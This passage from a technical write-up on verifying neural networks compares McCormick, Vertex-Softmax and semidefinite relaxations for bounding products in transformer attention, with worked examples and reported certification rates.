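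A mixed-integer solver can do the splitting itself, using binary variables to select a piece of each enclosure. Two earlier mixed-integer tools, OvertPoly and OVERTVerify, took 3,941 and 16,348 seconds on the car problem, while CLIPPER took 79 seconds and CORA, which uses zonotopes, took 13. The two mixed-integer tools also require ReLU controllers and could handle only 4 of the 12 benchmark problems.

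### When products share factors

Even without splitting, a verifier can get tighter bounds by relaxing several products together. But if each variable occurs in only one product, as in a single attention score, Al-Khayyal's formula for sums implies that bounding the terms separately is just as tight on the box.

Matrix products reuse their factors, however. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the attention weights that two words give to a third word, and let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be two entries of the third word's value vector. All four products occur in the layer's output, and the rest of the network combines them with coefficients of either sign, for instance as

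$$S = x_1y_1 + x_1y_2 + x_2y_1 - x_2y_2.$$

Let all four variables lie in $[0, 1]$. When they all equal $1/2$, the McCormick bounds put each product between 0 and $1/2$, so term by term $S$ lies between $-1/2$ and $3/2$. But the inequalities

$$x_1 + y_1 - 1 \;\le\; S \;\le\; x_1 + y_1$$

hold on the whole box. (The differences are linear in each variable separately, so it is enough to check the 16 corners.) At the centre they give $[0, 1]$, half the width.

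The term-by-term bounds fail because they can't all be reached together. Linderoth describes the envelope at a point as the smallest weighted average of the function over corners whose weighted average is that point. At the centre, each variable is 0 on half the weight and 1 on the other half. The average of a product $xy$ is therefore 0 only if $x$ and $y$ differ at every corner used, and $1/2$ only if they are equal at every corner used. Reaching the lower bound on $S$ requires $x_1 \ne y_1$, $x_1 \ne y_2$, $x_2 \ne y_1$ and $x_2 = y_2$ at every corner used. The first three conditions force $x_2 \ne y_2$, which contradicts the fourth.

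The same reasoning gives a general rule, stated on a graph with a point for each variable and a line for each product. The term-by-term lower bound is exact everywhere on the unit box if and only if every loop contains an even number of positive terms, and the upper bound is exact everywhere if and only if every loop contains an even number of negative terms. $S$ has one loop, with three positive terms and one negative, so neither bound is exact everywhere.

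An even count is enough for the lower bound because the variables can then be split into two groups, with positive terms joining variables from different groups and negative terms joining variables from the same group. Suppose $r$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a variable with value $p$ is set to 1 if $r < p$ in the first group or $r > 1 - p$ in the second, and to 0 otherwise. The corners drawn this way average to the original point, and the average of every term equals its lower bound. Reusing a factor is therefore harmless when there are no loops, as in $xy_1 + xy_2$.

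Misener, Smadbeck and Floudas characterized the functions for which the McCormick relaxation is exact, and *Bounding the gap between the McCormick relaxation and the convex hull* (2015) gives an alternative proof. It also studies how loose the relaxation can be, measured by the distance between the McCormick bounds divided by the distance between the true envelopes. It improves Luedtke, Namazifar and Linderoth's earlier bound on this ratio and proves that the new bound is asymptotically tight.

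No constant bounds the ratio for all sizes. An example is the sum of all $n^2$ products of $n$ variables $x_i$ and $n$ variables $y_j$, with signs from a Hadamard matrix, a square array of $\pm 1$ whose rows are orthogonal. At the centre of the box, the term-by-term bounds are $n^2/2$ apart, but the true envelopes are at most $n^{3/2}/2$ apart, so the ratio is at least $\sqrt{n}$, which is 8 for $n = 64$. The coefficients in a trained network need not have such an unfavourable pattern, so the typical loss of tightness could be much smaller.

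McCormick bounds also lose tightness when linear constraints link the variables. Khademnia (2023), in *Convexification of Bilinear Terms over Network Polytopes*, notes that the McCormick relaxation gives the convex hull of a product over a box but often gives weak bounds over more complicated regions. In attention, the weights in a word's row sum to 1, so with two words that have the same value $v$, $w_1 v + w_2 v = v$. If all three variables have the range $[0, 1]$ and equal $1/2$, the sum is $1/2$, but bounding each product separately allows any sum from 0 to 1.

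### An exact bound on a weighted softmax

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi bound the weights of a row together. Suppose that the verifier knows an interval $[l_j, u_j]$ for each score $s_j$ and a fixed coefficient $c_j$ for each weight. Their method, Vertex-Softmax, computes the exact minimum of

$$\frac{\sum_j c_j e^{s_j}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

over all scores in these intervals.

If all scores but one are fixed, this ratio only rises or only falls as the remaining score increases, so some minimum has every score at an end of its interval. With $K$ scores that still leaves $2^K$ combinations. To reduce them, let $\rho$ be the minimum and write $y_j = e^{s_j}$. Then

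$$\sum_j (c_j - \rho)\, y_j \ge 0$$

for all allowed scores, with equality at the minimum. The minimum of the ratio therefore also minimizes this sum, in which each $y_j$ can be chosen separately. Scores with $c_j < \rho$ go to their upper ends, and those with $c_j > \rho$ to their lower ends. (Those with $c_j = \rho$ can go to either.) After sorting the coefficients, only the cutoff is unknown, which leaves $K + 1$ candidates.

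With coefficients $-1$, 0 and 2 and every score in $[-1, 1]$, raising none, one, two or all three of the scores gives 0.333, $-0.574$, $-0.342$ and 0.333, so the minimum is $-0.574$. Bounding each weight separately and adding the worst cases gives $-0.660$.

In attention, the coefficients are not fixed, because the values vary with the input. Vertex-CROWN, the verifier built around this calculation, replaces each value by its lower bound, after multiplying it by the coefficients from the later layers. The replacement is sound because attention weights are never negative:

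$$\sum_j w_j v_j \;\ge\; \sum_j w_j\, l_{v_j} \;\ge\; \min_{s}\, \sum_j \mathrm{softmax}(s)_j\, l_{v_j}.$$

The sum of these minima over all rows and attention heads, plus a lower bound on the remaining terms, is a lower bound on the margin.

Vertex-CROWN thus avoids a McCormick plane for the second multiplication in attention, though it can still use such planes to bound the scores. For a single product, its first step is weaker than $L_1$, which can be written as

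$$L_1 = l_v w + l_w (v - l_v).$$

Vertex-CROWN keeps only the term $l_v w$. The part it omits is small when the lower bound on the weight is close to zero, and omitting it lets the verifier treat the softmax exactly.

The largest gains were on small digit classifiers with one attention layer. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi report these shares of correctly classified images certified, when each pixel can change by up to $\epsilon$:

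| Task | $\epsilon$ | CROWN | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, 16 patches | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0 or 1, 16 patches | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| 0 or 1, 49 patches | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten digits, 16 patches | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| All ten digits, 16 patches | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

These gains are measured against CROWN with fixed relaxations and would be smaller against a tuned verifier. Against α-CROWN, which tunes its slopes, the results were mixed. On one small attention block, Vertex-CROWN certified 12 of 24 cases and α-CROWN certified 6, while a branch-and-bound verifier with 600 seconds per case certified 7. On a block with a residual connection, α-CROWN certified more cases than Vertex-CROWN at $\epsilon = 0.03$ (41.0% against 33.7%) but fewer at $\epsilon = 0.05$ (6.7% against 16.3%). Vertex-CROWN took less than a tenth of a second per case in these tests,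 and α-CROWN took 1.5 to 3.7 seconds.

For complete blocks with a feed-forward part, they used the better of the CROWN and Vertex-CROWN bounds for each rival class. On images of clothing at $\epsilon = 0.02$, this raised certified accuracy from 5.6% to 14.0%, for a model with an ordinary accuracy of 70.8%. In a similar test on digits, the combined method took about 1.1 seconds per image instead of 0.1. The softmax calculation took 0.0002 seconds, and nearly all the rest was spent bounding the scores, values and later layers.

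The softmax step cannot be improved using only the coefficients and the score intervals, because some scores in those intervals attain the bound. The remaining error comes from information the verifier discarded before that step. In one diagnostic test on a tiny model, about three quarters of the gap came from replacing the values by their lower bounds, and the rest from treating the scores as independent. All the models had a single attention block and no layer normalisation, so the experiments don't show whether deep transformers would see the same gains.

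### Semidefinite relaxations

The McCormick planes come from multiplying pairs of variable bounds. The reformulation-linearization technique (RLT) extends this to any pair of linear constraints and replaces each product of variables with a new variable. For example, multiplying $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ by $v$ gives $w_1v + w_2v = v$, which bounding each product separately does not enforce.

A semidefinite relaxation puts variables for all pairwise products and squares into a matrix $P$. If $z$ is the vector of the original variables, the true matrix is $P = zz^{\mathsf T}$. The relaxation requires only that $P - zz^{\mathsf T}$ be positive semidefinite, so for every weighted sum of the variables, the value that $P$ gives for its square must be at least the actual square.

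This makes squares easy to bound. In the example $xy - t$ with $x = y = t$, the variable for the product is at least $t^2$, so the margin is at least $t^2 - t \ge -1/4$, which is the exact bound, obtained without any splitting.

For a product of two separate factors it gains nothing, since no convex relaxation can beat the McCormick envelopes on a rectangle. On the unit square, with the variables for $x^2$ and $y^2$ limited by their chords, the semidefinite constraint allows the product's variable to be anywhere within

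$$\sqrt{x(1-x)\,y(1-y)}$$

of $xy$. At $(1/2, 1/4)$ this gives a lower bound of about $-0.09$, while the McCormick planes give 0. *Aggregation of Bilinear Bipartite Equality Constraints* (2024) likewise notes that the McCormick relaxation does better than the semidefinite one on some problems whose products each take one factor from each of two groups.

The semidefinite constraint becomes useful when products share factors. For the sum $S$ of four products, the bounds at the centre are:

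| Relaxation | Lower bound on $S$ | Upper bound on $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| McCormick, term by term | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Semidefinite, with chords for the squares | −0.207 | 1.207 |
| Both together | −0.207 | 1.207 |
| Convex hull | 0 | 1 |

Combining the two relaxations therefore doesn't always give the convex hull, even with four variables. *On the Ω(n) SDP relaxation gap for Submodular Box-Constrained Quadratic Programming* (2026) proves a related result for a family of four-variable minimization problems. A semidefinite relaxation with McCormick constraints has a minimum of $\sqrt{3} - 7/4$, about $-0.018$, while the true minimum is 0.

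Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio (2022), in *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations*, apply the combination to ordinary ReLU networks. These contain no multiplications of varying quantities, but products appear once the verifier writes $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ as

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y(y - z) = 0.$$

Lan and colleagues use a separate matrix for each pair of neighbouring layers, which is smaller than one matrix for the whole network. For products of activations from the two layers, they add the inequalities corresponding to $L_1$, $U_1$ and $U_2$, but not $L_2$. Adding all of these inequalities takes a lot of computation, so for each neuron they first add those for the inputs with the largest weights. In tests on random networks, the first 20% of these constraints brought most of the improvement.

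On two digit classifiers with 100 neurons per hidden layer, the shares of images certified were:

| Method | 5 hidden layers | 8 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear program | 21% | 18% |
| β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier | 69.9% | 62.0% |
| Layered semidefinite relaxation | 75% | 35% |
| The same with product constraints | 90% | 70% |
| Upper bound from attack | 91% | 86% |

On the smaller network, the method certifies almost every image on which an attack fails. But it took about 55 minutes per image, compared with 32 for the semidefinite relaxation without product constraints. On the larger network, it took three hours instead of two. These times are estimates from five images, using interval arithmetic for the initial bounds, while the certified shares in the table use tighter initial bounds.

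Their main reported improvement, from 0% to 82% of images certified on a network with about ten thousand neurons, is over a linear program. Plain interval bounds already certify 80% of the images on that network, which was trained to make such bounds tight. The extra two percentage points took more than an hour and a half of computation per image.

Attention would require far larger matrices. In a transformer layer with a hidden size of 256 and an input of 32 words, the queries and keys together have 16,384 entries. A single matrix of all their pairwise products would contain about 134 million distinct entries, although the attention scores use only 262,144 of those products.
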